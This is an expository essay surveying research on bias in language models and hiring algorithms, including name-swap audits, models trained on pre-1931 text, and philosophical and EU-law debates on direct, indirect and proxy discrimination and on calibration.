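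Audits that vary only the applicant's name give different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

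GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, said yes to the White name alone in 953 pairs and to the Black name alone in 443. The gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on an experiment in which real employers received 83,000 fictional applications and favoured White names by 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no significant gap.

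Results for sex changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first over-corrected for the prejudice in the pretraining text and later came closer to neutrality. This is a hypothesis, and the claim about 2023 depends on one model. The names came from published experiments, so newer models may have learned about this kind of test from their training text. Good results on a familiar test would not show that a model is fair in other situations.

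Other audits disagree, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, the models' advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, especially those associated with Black women. Another used 750,000 prompts and found that recommendations on hiring and pay favoured White women's names. In a third, hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

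The same summary describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose their 36 comparisons in advance and changed only the name on each application. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, none showed a significant difference. Switching between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the names did.

The wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download. The models favoured non-White candidates over White ones when an advertisement used inclusive language, and White candidates over non-White ones when it used phrases such as "cultural fit". Averaging the results across both kinds of advertisement could hide both disparities.

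The contrast between names and dialect is consistent with Hofmann's explanation, because names are a well-known source of discrimination and dialect is not. But the tests also differed in what the models saw and how they could answer. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, two files were identical except for the name, and the model could answer only yes or no. Törnberg's models saw only a short text. A dialect gap of 30 points in hireability would probably shrink if the model also saw that the candidate had a degree and ten years of experience.

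### Models trained only on old text

If language models absorb attitudes from text, models trained on older text should show older attitudes. Several groups have trained models only on text written up to a fixed year, which allows a rough test. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove what a modern model has learned from later writing, so asking one to imitate an earlier period is a poor substitute.

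One of the largest such models is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral judgements with those of GPT-5.5. They took 12 questions from old opinion surveys, on subjects such as contraception, abortion and paid work for married women, and turned them into unfinished sentences. They had each model complete every sentence 25 times and generally took its most common verdict as its answer. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the 12 questions. Talkie completed the sentence about interracial marriage with the verdict that it is "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are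 hostile to harmony in marriage".

The researchers chose contested subjects, so the figure of 10 out of 12 overstates how much the models would differ on moral questions in general. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, and the researchers then restricted it to a positive or negative verdict.

Later text can get into the training data of these models. Talkie has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations, even though Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents written after 1930. They also used Claude, a modern model, to judge and refine the conversational version. These influences are unlikely to explain the contrast with GPT-5.5, since modern material should make Talkie's answers more modern.

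The larger problem is that Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size and later training as well as in training text. Levine and colleagues built a better comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie, but trained on web pages. They used it to compare knowledge and skills, not attitudes. The release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons, so researchers could put the same moral questions to Talkie and its twin.

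Models trained on old text express open prejudice in only some outputs. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model wrote that Jewish tavern-keepers spread drunkenness and were unfit for public office. A larger model wrote in the style of a population study and made up contradictory numbers.

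Kocur also gave the larger model 2,577 prompts taken from documents that did not mention any national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4 per cent). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. That suggests a rate of a little over 1 per cent of all the continuations, but with so few passages the uncertainty spans a factor of seven. Five modern language models classified a slightly earlier set of passages using the same written criterion, and the share classified as prejudiced ranged from 6 to 40 per cent across the models.

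These models reflect the text they were trained on, which may differ from what most people believed at the time. Talkie's verdicts matched majority opinion in the earliest available surveys on only five of the eight questions that came from Gallup polls, though some of those surveys took place decades after 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent past writing, warns that a model of texts may not represent the minds of the people who wrote them.

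Few people published anything, and libraries kept and later scanned the work of even fewer. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters Talkie invents are often London professionals, such as physicians or journalists. Four-fifths of Kocur's text came from a single digitising institution. A prejudice in such a model may therefore belong to the educated minority whose writing survived.

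### Tracing an output to the text

The most direct way to find the source of an output is to search the training text, if the developer has kept or published it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, with a model that should have had no information from after 1913. The model gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to later volumes of long-running publications, which had passed the date filter because the catalogue dated them by the year the series began.

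A search like this works for facts that appear in few places, but a model can learn an attitude from millions of passages, none of which states it outright. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may also have absorbed later social values, which are hard to detect. For attitudes, a search can show that prejudiced passages exist and that the model could have learned from them, but not that they caused a particular output.

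Comparing a model's probabilities with frequencies in its training text gives evidence about where the whole pattern came from. In the nurse example, a probability of 0.8 for "she" matches the text, which is evidence that the text is the source. A probability of 0.5 would suggest that something else, probably later training, had changed the association. The result depends on what the researcher counts, since counts of pronouns and of phrases such as "male nurse" can suggest opposite associations. A match is also only a correlation, because a text that uses "she" for nurses probably contains many other signs of the same association.

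A filtering experiment can show whether particular passages cause a model's bias. Researchers remove the suspect passages, train a new model from scratch and compare it with the original. They should also train a control model with the same amount of text removed at random, because losing any text might have the same effect. Repeated pretraining is expensive, so such experiments are hard to run on the largest models, and results from small models may not apply to them.

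If removing passages from the training data doesn't change a model's output, those passages may still have contributed to it. A researcher could delete every sentence about nurses who are women, and the model might still learn to associate nursing with women from sentences about midwives and matrons. Filters also make mistakes, removing too little or too much. The filter for Talkie let through facts that have dates attached, and attitudes may be harder to catch because they have no dates to search for. A filter for insults that removes too much African American English would also change what the model learns about the dialect.

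Researchers can also add text instead of removing it, as Li and colleagues did with their deliberately biased biographies. Such an experiment shows that biased text can change a model, but not that similar text caused the biases of a model already in use.

Testing the same model before and after fine-tuning can narrow down the source of a bias. If the pretrained model already links a dialect with stupidity, preference raters cannot have introduced the association, though they may have strengthened or failed to remove it. If a disparity appears only after fine-tuning, the pretraining text alone does not explain it. The comparison requires access to the pretrained model, which companies often do not release. Gao and colleagues tested only finished models, so their audit cannot show whether the reversal after 2023 came from different text or different fine-tuning.

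## Whether discrimination by algorithm is a different kind of act

When an algorithm treats a group unequally, several people have usually acted first. In an invented example, a police officer who distrusts Black men stops one of them, finds cannabis and arrests him. A clerk enters the arrest in a database. An engineer builds a model to help shops avoid hiring thieves and uses arrests as the label. The model gives a high risk score to a Black applicant from the arrested man's neighbourhood. A shop manager who rejects everyone with a high score turns the applicant down.

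| Act | Does it discriminate? | Is it algorithmic? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer makes the arrest | Yes, directly | No |
| The clerk records it | No, if the clerk records every arrest in the same way | No |
| The engineer chooses arrests as the label | Indirectly, if the disadvantage to Black applicants is unjustified | No, though it shapes an algorithm |
| The model scores the applicant | Disputed | Yes |
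| The manager rejects the applicant | Indirectly, if the disadvantage is unjustified | Only in that the manager follows a fixed rule |

The arrest is the only act that certainly discriminates, and it involves no computer. The answers in the last column depend on what counts as an algorithm. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, distinguishes a narrow sense, in which software or a person applies a precise formula to data, from a broad sense that covers any procedure for extracting patterns from data. In the broad sense, a hiring committee uses an algorithm, and so does a police officer who has formed a view of what offenders look like.

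The engineer's choice and the finished model may also need to be judged differently. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen follows Eidelson in separating discrimination in choosing a policy from discrimination in the policy itself. In one of Thomsen's examples, an employer who wants to avoid hiring women favours applicants who went to certain schools and have certain hobbies, but his ideas about what men and women do are so outdated that the policy doesn't disadvantage women. Thomsen would say the employer discriminated directly in choosing the policy, although the policy itself is harmless. Similarly, an engineer who chose to use arrests to exclude Black applicants would discriminate directly, even if a well-meaning engineer had built an identical model.

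### A printed table, an ignored score and a forgotten manager

Suppose the shop replaces its computer with a clerk, who looks up each applicant's score in a printed table of the model's outputs. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, by the same rule. If the computer's scores were unfair, it is hard to see how printing them would make them fair. Lippert-Rasmussen uses a similar example, in which the same people apply for two vacancies, one filled by a committee and the other by a computer, and the verdicts are identical. He finds it incredible that an applicant could complain of unfair bias in only one case. The printed table is a stricter test, because a committee could reach the same verdicts for different reasons, and on some theories of discrimination the reasons matter.

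A clerk who scores applicants from a short table might notice that those from one neighbourhood always score badly, and refuse to continue. A clerk could not realistically do this with a table of every combination of 30 yes-or-no features, which would have more than a billion rows. Using a computer can therefore make discrimination harder to notice, but it does not change whether an act is discrimination.

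Now suppose the model is fair, but the manager dislikes women and rejects the women with the best scores. This is ordinary direct discrimination. The manager would have done the same thing if the shop had never bought the model, so discrimination is not algorithmic merely because an algorithm is present.

Thomsen uses a more extreme example to argue that a score alone may not discriminate against anyone. A model diagnoses a dangerous disease more accurately because its features include gender and ethnicity. If doctors treat everyone it identifies as ill, no group is worse off. In a racist and sexist dystopia, the authorities instead kill the women and members of ethnic minorities whom the model identifies as ill. The model's predictions are the same in both societies, which suggests that the discrimination lies in how people use them.

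This argument is about accurate predictions with a single cut-off for everyone, but the hospital programme's scores understated Black patients' needs before any doctor acted on them. Thomsen could reply that the scores predicted spending accurately and that the fault lay in using them to measure need. But that reply would excuse almost every model, even one that copies a prejudiced manager's verdicts, because that model also accurately predicts the labels it was trained on.

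In the last case, a manager marked women down for twenty years and then died. Nobody at the firm knows about the biased ratings, and a model trained on them repeats the pattern. No living person has treated women worse on purpose. But if the manager had left a written rule to deduct five points from every woman and successors had followed it without thinking, few people would deny that the firm was discriminating. A model that uses sex as a feature can apply the same rule in numerical form.

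Thomsen tests whether intention matters by comparing four versions of a hiring model. The employer either wants to avoid hiring women or has no such aim, and the features include either gender itself or characteristics that predict performance only because they correlate with gender. Thomsen thinks the model discriminates directly if it uses gender and indirectly if it uses the correlated characteristics, whatever the employer's aims. Those aims are relevant only to the employer's own act of choosing the features.

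The philosopher Andrew Altman distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination differently. Literacy tests in the American South did not mention race, but he counts their use to stop Black people from voting as direct discrimination because the people who designed and applied them were thinking about race. Thomsen can accept that those people discriminated directly while classifying the tests themselves as indirectly discriminatory.

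### The case for a difference

Nardocci (2026), in *Discrimination Revised*, argues that discrimination involving AI is a separate form of unjust treatment, because people and machines produce it together. Nardocci accepts that human prejudice is still the cause of both kinds, but holds that the conduct differs. The argument has two main premises, that a machine has no intentions and that it sorts people in ways no person thought of. A third premise, common in public debate, is scale.

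A model intends nothing, but people also discriminate without intending to, as when an unconscious bias affects a manager's judgement. The model's lack of intention matters most to someone who, like Eidelson, thinks discrimination is wrong because it fails to give a person's interests equal weight. A model does not weigh anyone's interests, so on this theory the wrong must lie with someone who built, bought or used it. In the case of the forgotten manager, it might lie with the manager, or with staff who never checked the ratings. But the same puzzle about who did wrong arises with a written rule whose author is dead, so it is not unique to computers.

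Nardocci's point about sorting is stronger. A model may group people by their taste in films, whether they own a smartphone or where they are, and the groups can shift as the data change. It may also rely on features that correlate with one another and have only a remote connection to race or sex. Suppose a model marks down people who apply late at night from an old phone. If most of them are women, the model puts women at a disadvantage, as older forms of discrimination did, but it does so through features with no obvious link to sex. If the applicants share no protected attribute, Nardocci concedes that this is not discrimination in the legal sense. It isn't discrimination under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition either, because late-night applicants with old phones are not a socially salient group.

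Philosophers who think discrimination can be based on any trait would disagree. On their view, a model can discriminate against people who do not know they form a group and so cannot complain together. This is the best candidate for a new kind of discrimination, although a complicated set of human rules could have the same effect.

Scale can greatly increase the harm. If ten managers each reject half of all applicants, and their decisions are independent, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten (0.5¹⁰). If all ten use the same model for the same kind of job, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. Real decisions fall between these extremes, because managers often share prejudices and look for the same qualifications.

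A written rule can also operate on a large scale. Massachusetts applied its veterans' preference to civil service jobs across the state without a computer. The contrast is therefore between one rule applied to many cases and many separate judgements. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does can say that discrimination by a widely used model is worse than discrimination by a single manager, without saying that it is a different kind of wrong.

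### The case against a difference

The main argument against treating discrimination by algorithm as a different kind of act is that people judged each other by statistical patterns long before computers. Employers cannot observe how well an applicant will work, so they look at things that are easier to find out and have gone with good work in the past. Bank managers and security officers do the same. Hinsch points out in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that such statistical discrimination does not require hostility, false beliefs or mistakes in calculation. The objection that a model judges individuals by other people's records therefore also applies to employers, bank managers and security officers who judge this way.

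If human and algorithmic discrimination are the same problem, one measure should work for both. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of disparities that differences in qualifications do not justify. It would flag hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether a person or a model made them. The result does not depend on whether the decision-maker intended to discriminate or considered group membership. A shared measure removes one practical reason for treating the two kinds of decision separately, but it does not prove that they are wrong for the same reason.

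Someone who thinks algorithmic discrimination is a different kind of act can point out that people generalise from a few visible traits, whereas a model can combine hundreds, so it can recover a protected attribute that someone deliberately deleted. The full text of the master's applications, for instance, revealed gender almost perfectly even without a gender field. A decision based on such information is hard to classify as either direct or indirect discrimination.

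### Perfect proxies and non-direct discrimination

Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025) that some discrimination is neither direct nor indirect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view by changing the example of the employer who dismisses everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. In the changed version, every woman is below that height and every man is above it, so the employer would dismiss all the women and none of the men.

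Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen call this "non-direct" discrimination. It doesn't look direct, because the employer checks height and may never think about sex, but it doesn't look indirect either, because the rule works exactly as if the employer had checked sex. They think the category covers important kinds of algorithmic discrimination and some cases of implicit bias, in which people react to someone's race or sex without being aware of it.

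One difficulty is that the category has no clear boundary. If one man in 1,000 were below the minimum height, the rule would hardly become a different kind of act. The same is true of one man in 100, and further small steps lead back to the ordinary height rule. Defenders can accept a blurred boundary, since many useful categories have one, but they also need to say what follows from putting a rule in this category. An employer can sometimes justify indirect discrimination by showing that the job requires the rule. The new category has the same practical consequences as indirect discrimination if an employer can justify a perfect proxy in this way, and the same consequences as direct discrimination if not.

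### Inherent direct discrimination in EU law

European judges have already faced the choice between direct and indirect discrimination. EU law allows indirect discrimination if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but it almost never allows direct discrimination. According to Capellà Ricart (2024), legal scholars have mostly leaned towards treating algorithmic discrimination as indirect, partly because the systems are hard to understand and use many attributes at once.

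Weerts and colleagues argue that some algorithmic discrimination is direct. EU law recognises what they call inherent direct discrimination, in which a decision relies on a criterion inextricably linked to a protected attribute. In the *Dekker* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a decision based on pregnancy was a decision based on sex. Similarly, if a country does not let same-sex couples marry, a credit model that favours married people there discriminates directly on grounds of sexual orientation.

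British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men lost out, so the policy discriminated directly, even though it made no difference to most men.

The European court is less strict. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief was not directly discriminatory, because anyone may have a belief. But it said a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be directly discriminatory, since some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge, so the match between the criterion and the protected group need not be exact. But in *Jyske Finans*, the court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably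 linked to ethnic origin.

Weerts and colleagues suggest that courts usually ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected attribute. The woman in *Dekker* would not have been pregnant but for her sex. The criterion must also have had a significant influence on the decision. In a British case, a woman lost her job after her relationship with her manager ended. She argued that this would not have happened to a man, but the tribunal found that the breakdown of the relationship was the cause and her sex was only part of the background.

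For models, the hardest cases are likely to involve combinations of features. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone does not reveal sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man. A model could find a much more complicated combination, and it is unclear how much complexity a court would accept.

Weerts and colleagues look for such links in the Adult dataset. The feature that records a person's relationship to the householder has mutual information of only 0.271 with sex, on a scale where 1 would make the two interchangeable. But almost everyone recorded as "husband" is male and almost everyone recorded as "wife" is female, so a court would almost certainly find an inextricable link for those two values. All 23 people from Laos in the data belong to a single racial category, but a court would be less likely to accept this link, because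 the group is so small and it is not clear that they would have been born elsewhere but for their race.

If a court finds such a link, accuracy is no defence. In *Test-Achats*, the European court ruled that insurers could not use gender to set premiums, although gender helps to predict claims. Lack of intent is no defence either. In a set of slides, Kelly-Lyth, a co-author of the paper, contrasts this with American disparate treatment, which requires either intent or an explicit classification. A firm that deletes sex from its data but keeps a near-perfect substitute is therefore at greater legal risk in Europe.

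Nardocci believes that existing law will fail to catch unequal treatment based on proxies. The European cases show that it can catch some, though Weerts and colleagues warn that judges have relied on intuition and have sometimes been inconsistent. Weerts and colleagues offer their own tests as a way to spot the clearest cases, and a model that passes them could still discriminate directly in some other way.

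Different writers would therefore classify the same model differently:

| What the model uses | Thomsen | Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen | EU law, according to Weerts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| A perfect proxy for sex | Indirect | Non-direct | Direct, if the link is inextricable |
| A rough proxy, such as height | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |

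### Whether direct discrimination is worse

The classification matters less if direct discrimination is no worse than indirect. Thomsen suspects that the law is stricter about direct discrimination because many people believe it is worse, and examines two reasons for that belief.

One reason to think direct discrimination is worse is that it involves a bad state of mind. Thomsen doubts that this makes the act worse, rather than the person who does it. In any case, a model has no state of mind, and in the four hiring examples an employer who disliked women could have built either kind of model.

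Thomsen uses two artificial models to dispute the other reason, that direct discrimination is stronger because it affects everyone in the group. In the first model, gender can change an applicant's score by at most 2 points, while a neutral feature can change it by 100. The second model does not use gender, but it gives a weight of 5,000 to a feature that correlates with gender and 100 to the neutral feature. The second model discriminates only indirectly, yet it can do far more damage.

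Thomsen concedes in a footnote that this could not happen if both models predicted the same outcome as accurately as possible and the correlated feature was useful only because it indicated gender. The feature would then get no more weight than gender itself. The postcode example is consistent with this, since a model that knew each applicant's group would have given the two groups scores 10 percentage points apart, while the model using postcode gave the two areas scores only 6 points apart. Thomsen's models therefore show that direct discrimination is not always stronger, but they do not show that deleting a protected attribute makes discrimination worse.

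Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad when and because it causes harm. If the same is true of direct discrimination, what matters is how much harm a model does, not whether its discrimination is direct or indirect. Thomsen allows that direct discrimination may more often send a demeaning message, a point to which Hellman would give much more weight. The law could also have a practical reason to be stricter about direct discrimination, because a court can apply a flat ban more easily than weigh harms.

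### One standard of fairness for people and models

Some philosophers require more of algorithms than most people require of human decision-makers. The dispute about COMPAS is the main example. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly classified 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as dangerous, compared with 23.5 per cent of White defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant the same risk for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair, and that calibration is necessary for a fair procedure.

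Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that nobody expects calibration from a hiring committee. In the paper's example, past discrimination has kept women from getting the experience a job requires. The committee judges men and women equally well, recognising 90 per cent of the qualified applicants of each sex and turning down 90 per cent of the unqualified ones.

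| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Qualified, and judged so | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 162/194 = 84% | 18/66 = 27% |

The committee's approval is much better evidence about a man than about a woman, so its verdicts are not calibrated. But if researchers sent it identical applications under men's and women's names, they would find no bias. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree with them.

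Three claims then conflict: uncalibrated verdicts are not unfair in hiring, they are unfair in sentencing, and hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the claim about sentencing, at least where the lack of calibration comes from a real difference between the groups' rates of reoffending.

A critic could say instead that hiring and sentencing differ, and Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible reasons. The use of a computer does not seem to matter, as the example of the two vacancies suggests. It also does not seem to matter that prison is a harm and a job is a benefit, since a court could describe a short sentence as a benefit and a job may turn out to be a bad one. The state's role in sentencing does not seem to matter either, since a public employer's hiring seems no different from a private firm's. These replies put the burden of proof on anyone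 who sees a difference, but Lippert-Rasmussen admits that they do not settle the matter.

Another option is to keep calibration as a requirement for courts and conclude that the hiring committee is unfair too. To calibrate its verdicts, the committee would have to be stricter with women, because even if it approved all 500 men, 36 per cent of them would be qualified, compared with 27 per cent of the women it approves now. If it judged men as before and still recognised the same 18 qualified women, it could wrongly approve only about four of the 480 unqualified women, instead of 48. In practice, a stricter standard would also exclude some qualified women. The uncomfortable consequence is that women would face a harder test because earlier discrimination had left fewer of them qualified.

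Lippert-Rasmussen adds that under this revised standard, men could complain of bias even if the committee gave every man a few extra points. The verdicts would not be calibrated as long as an approved man was still more likely to be qualified than an approved woman. But it is hard to believe that men would be the victims of such a system.

Defenders of calibration could object that they require it of scores, not of yes-or-no verdicts. Calibrated scores can lead to decisions that are more reliable for one group, as in the example of the invented bank. But that cannot explain the committee's results if it approves only people who are more likely than not to be qualified. With calibrated scores, at least half of the women it approved would then be qualified, but only 27 per cent were.

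Medicine gives a better reason to revise the human standard. A doctor who ignored sex when estimating the risk of breast cancer would overestimate it for men and underestimate it for women, and nobody would call that fair. It may be reasonable to require calibration when an accurate prediction helps the person it is about, as it usually does in medicine. Sentencing is more like hiring, since an accurate prediction that someone is dangerous does not help that person. On this view, the right standard depends on the purpose of the decision, but it can still be the same for people and models.

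Lippert-Rasmussen also uses Long's own argument against calibration. Long holds that a statistical inequality makes a procedure unfair to people only if it gives them a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. COMPAS doesn't use race, so a Black defendant would have received the same score if he had been White and otherwise the same. The higher false positive rate therefore gives him no complaint. But an unqualified man who applies to the committee has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, and would have the same chance if he were a woman. By Long's reasoning, he has no complaint about the lack of calibration either.

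Both arguments depend on what "everything else" includes. If the defendant had been White, he might well have had a better education and a job, and so a lower score. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that Long can set this difference aside because the complaint is only about the procedure, but the difference would matter in judging whether society had treated the defendant justly. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that people and algorithms should meet the same standard of fairness, but less sure what that standard is. The argument does not show that courts should adjust COMPAS scores, because courts must also consider public safety and the legal system's legitimacy.

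### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Discrimination by algorithm may leave different evidence from discrimination by a person, even if it is not a different kind of act. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that it can be easier to prove. In their view, the basic problem in regulating discrimination is attribution, or finding out what caused a disparity. With an algorithm, investigators can separately examine the outcome the developers chose to predict, the features they considered and the training sample.

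A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason, forget it or never have known it. An auditor cannot ask the manager to judge the same application again as if it came from a man, but can easily do this with a model, as Gao and colleagues showed in their hiring audit. Sending fictional applications to real employers can reveal patterns across many decisions, but it does not explain any single rejection.

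Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these benefits "do not happen automatically". Their later paper, *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), adds that the way people now use algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination, and that discrimination will become easier to detect only if law and regulation change. At a minimum, developers would have to keep their training data, a record of their choices and each version of the model, and courts or regulators would need the power to inspect them. Researchers were able to examine the hospital programme's model in this way, but outsiders were never able to examine Amazon's CV tool.

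This advantage disappears without access to the model. Nardocci argues that the opacity of AI systems makes discrimination harder to prove, because a claimant may not be able to find out which features affected a decision or how the system treated other people. This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' claim. A rejected applicant may learn less from a secret model than from a manager who has to testify in court, but an investigator with full access can learn more from the model.

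Someone with access to a model can run it again with one detail changed to see what affects the score, but this does not show whether the label was a good one. In the hospital case, researchers also needed independent records of illness. If a manager can overrule the model, that part of the decision is as hard to examine as any other human judgement. But if the manager keeps rejecting women to whom a fair model gave high scores, the firm's records will contain evidence against the manager.

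## Bias from an unequal society and bias from design choices

An investigator with full access to a model can often find which features and labels produce a disparity. It is harder to tell whether the developers caused the disparity or whether it already existed in society. Structural bias is disparity that comes from unequal social conditions and would remain even if every design choice were faultless. Design-level bias is disparity that the developers introduced through a design choice and could have avoided by choosing differently.

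The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of structural bias. The average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average White American, so a bank's model may give Black applicants lower scores on average even if every record is accurate and the model has no data on race. If the bank also has records of rent payments but leaves them out, and including them would narrow the gap in scores, then the part of the gap they would remove is design-level bias.

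The test depends on what "faultless" means. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) discusses an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women led 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Search results with 5 per cent women would have matched that figure, but Google changed its results to show more women. Whether the earlier results were at fault depends on whether the search is supposed to show who runs companies now or who could. A predictive model is usually judged by how accurately it predicts the true outcome. The test must also count only other ways of building the system as alternatives, because if not building it counted too, every disparity would be design-level.

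### Classifying bias by origin or by stage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential 1996 classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which distinguishes three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias "has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes", technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises when people use the system.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, instead ask at which stage of a project the harm enters. They list seven sources:

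| Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world is unequal, even if the data describe it perfectly |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some people |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor measure, or is less accurate for one group |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups in which the same feature means different things |
| Learning bias | The training objective widens gaps in performance |
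| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will be used on |
| Deployment bias | People use the model in a way its developers did not plan for |

Prejudiced managers' verdicts are preexisting bias for Friedman and Nissenbaum, because they come from people's attitudes, but measurement bias for Suresh and Guttag, because they are a poor measure of ability. Suresh and Guttag's historical bias is narrower than preexisting bias, since it covers only what would remain with perfect measurement. Feedback loops look like Friedman and Nissenbaum's emergent bias, but Suresh and Guttag mention them under measurement bias.

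Neither scheme exactly matches the distinction between structural and design-level bias. A prejudiced verdict used as a label is a design-level problem if the firm could have used a better label. If no better label exists, as with crimes that the police never detect, the disparity would remain however carefully anyone built the model. Structural bias can therefore come from false records as well as from accurate records of an unequal world.

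Sorting bias by the stage at which it arises helps in choosing a repair. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, a model misses heart attacks in women because its training data has too few such cases, and adding more women's records helps. The same step does not help a hiring model in the example, because that model learned from biased human ratings.

### Two explanations for the same records

In the hiring example, 400 of the 1,000 people in each group could do the job, but the managers recognised only 300 of the able people in group B. Suppose instead that the managers judged everyone correctly, but that worse schools had left only 300 people in group B able to do the job. The records would be the same. If the managers never approve anyone who cannot do the job, then

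share recorded as good = share who are able × share of able people whom the managers recognise.

For group B, the two explanations give:

Biased managers: 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30.

Unequal schooling: 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.30.

A mixture of the two explanations also fits the records. If 35 per cent of group B were able and the managers recognised six out of seven of them, the result would again be 0.30. The records give only the product of these two rates, so neither rate can be worked out from the records alone.

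More features would not settle the question. Suppose the files show that managers gave fewer good verdicts to people in group B than to people in group A with the same exam grades. The managers may have been prejudiced, or the same grade may have reflected less skill at the schools that group B attended. Training would produce the same model in either case, but the right response would differ. If the managers were biased, the model wrongly rejects 100 able people. If schooling was the cause, the model is accurate, and raising group B's total to 400 would mean hiring 100 people who cannot yet do the job.

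The first explanation is justified only if there is reason to believe that the groups are equally able, such as evidence of similar schooling, and the second only if there is reason to believe that the managers judged both groups equally well. The firm could test the managers by sending them identical applications under different names, but this would show only how they judge now. Even if the test found prejudice, the groups could also have had unequal schooling.

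Tracking the people the managers approved would not tell the two explanations apart either, because under both, all of them can do the job. The explanations differ on the people the managers rejected. If the managers were biased, 100 of the 700 rejected people in group B can do the job, and if schooling was the cause, none can. If the managers were biased, a paid trial for 50 of the 700, chosen at random, should find about seven people who can do the job. The chance of a reliable trial finding none would then be less than one in 2,000.

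### Two causes of the hospital disparity

A single disparity can come from both an unequal society and a design choice. In the hospital programme, Black patients' poorer access to care was a structural problem that the developers did not create, but they chose to use spending as the label. Changing the label removed 84 per cent of the excess illness that the manufacturer had found among Black patients.

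Equal spending on equally sick patients would probably have removed most of the disparity too. The disparity depended on both unequal spending and the design choice, so the shares that fixing each could remove may add up to more than 100 per cent. The 84 per cent figure therefore does not mean that design was responsible for 84 per cent of the disparity and society for the other 16.

Changing the label did not improve access to care. Black patients also had more chronic conditions on average. A model that predicts illness reflects this inequality by selecting more of them, and in this case the disparity in the scores helps the group that is worse off.

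### Mayson's argument about prediction

Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that the main source of racial inequality in criminal risk scores is prediction itself. The argument has three premises:

1. To predict is to assume that patterns in past data will continue unless somebody intervenes.
2. In the past data, the event that officials want to predict happened more often to Black people than to White people.
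3. An accurate method will therefore predict it more often for Black people.

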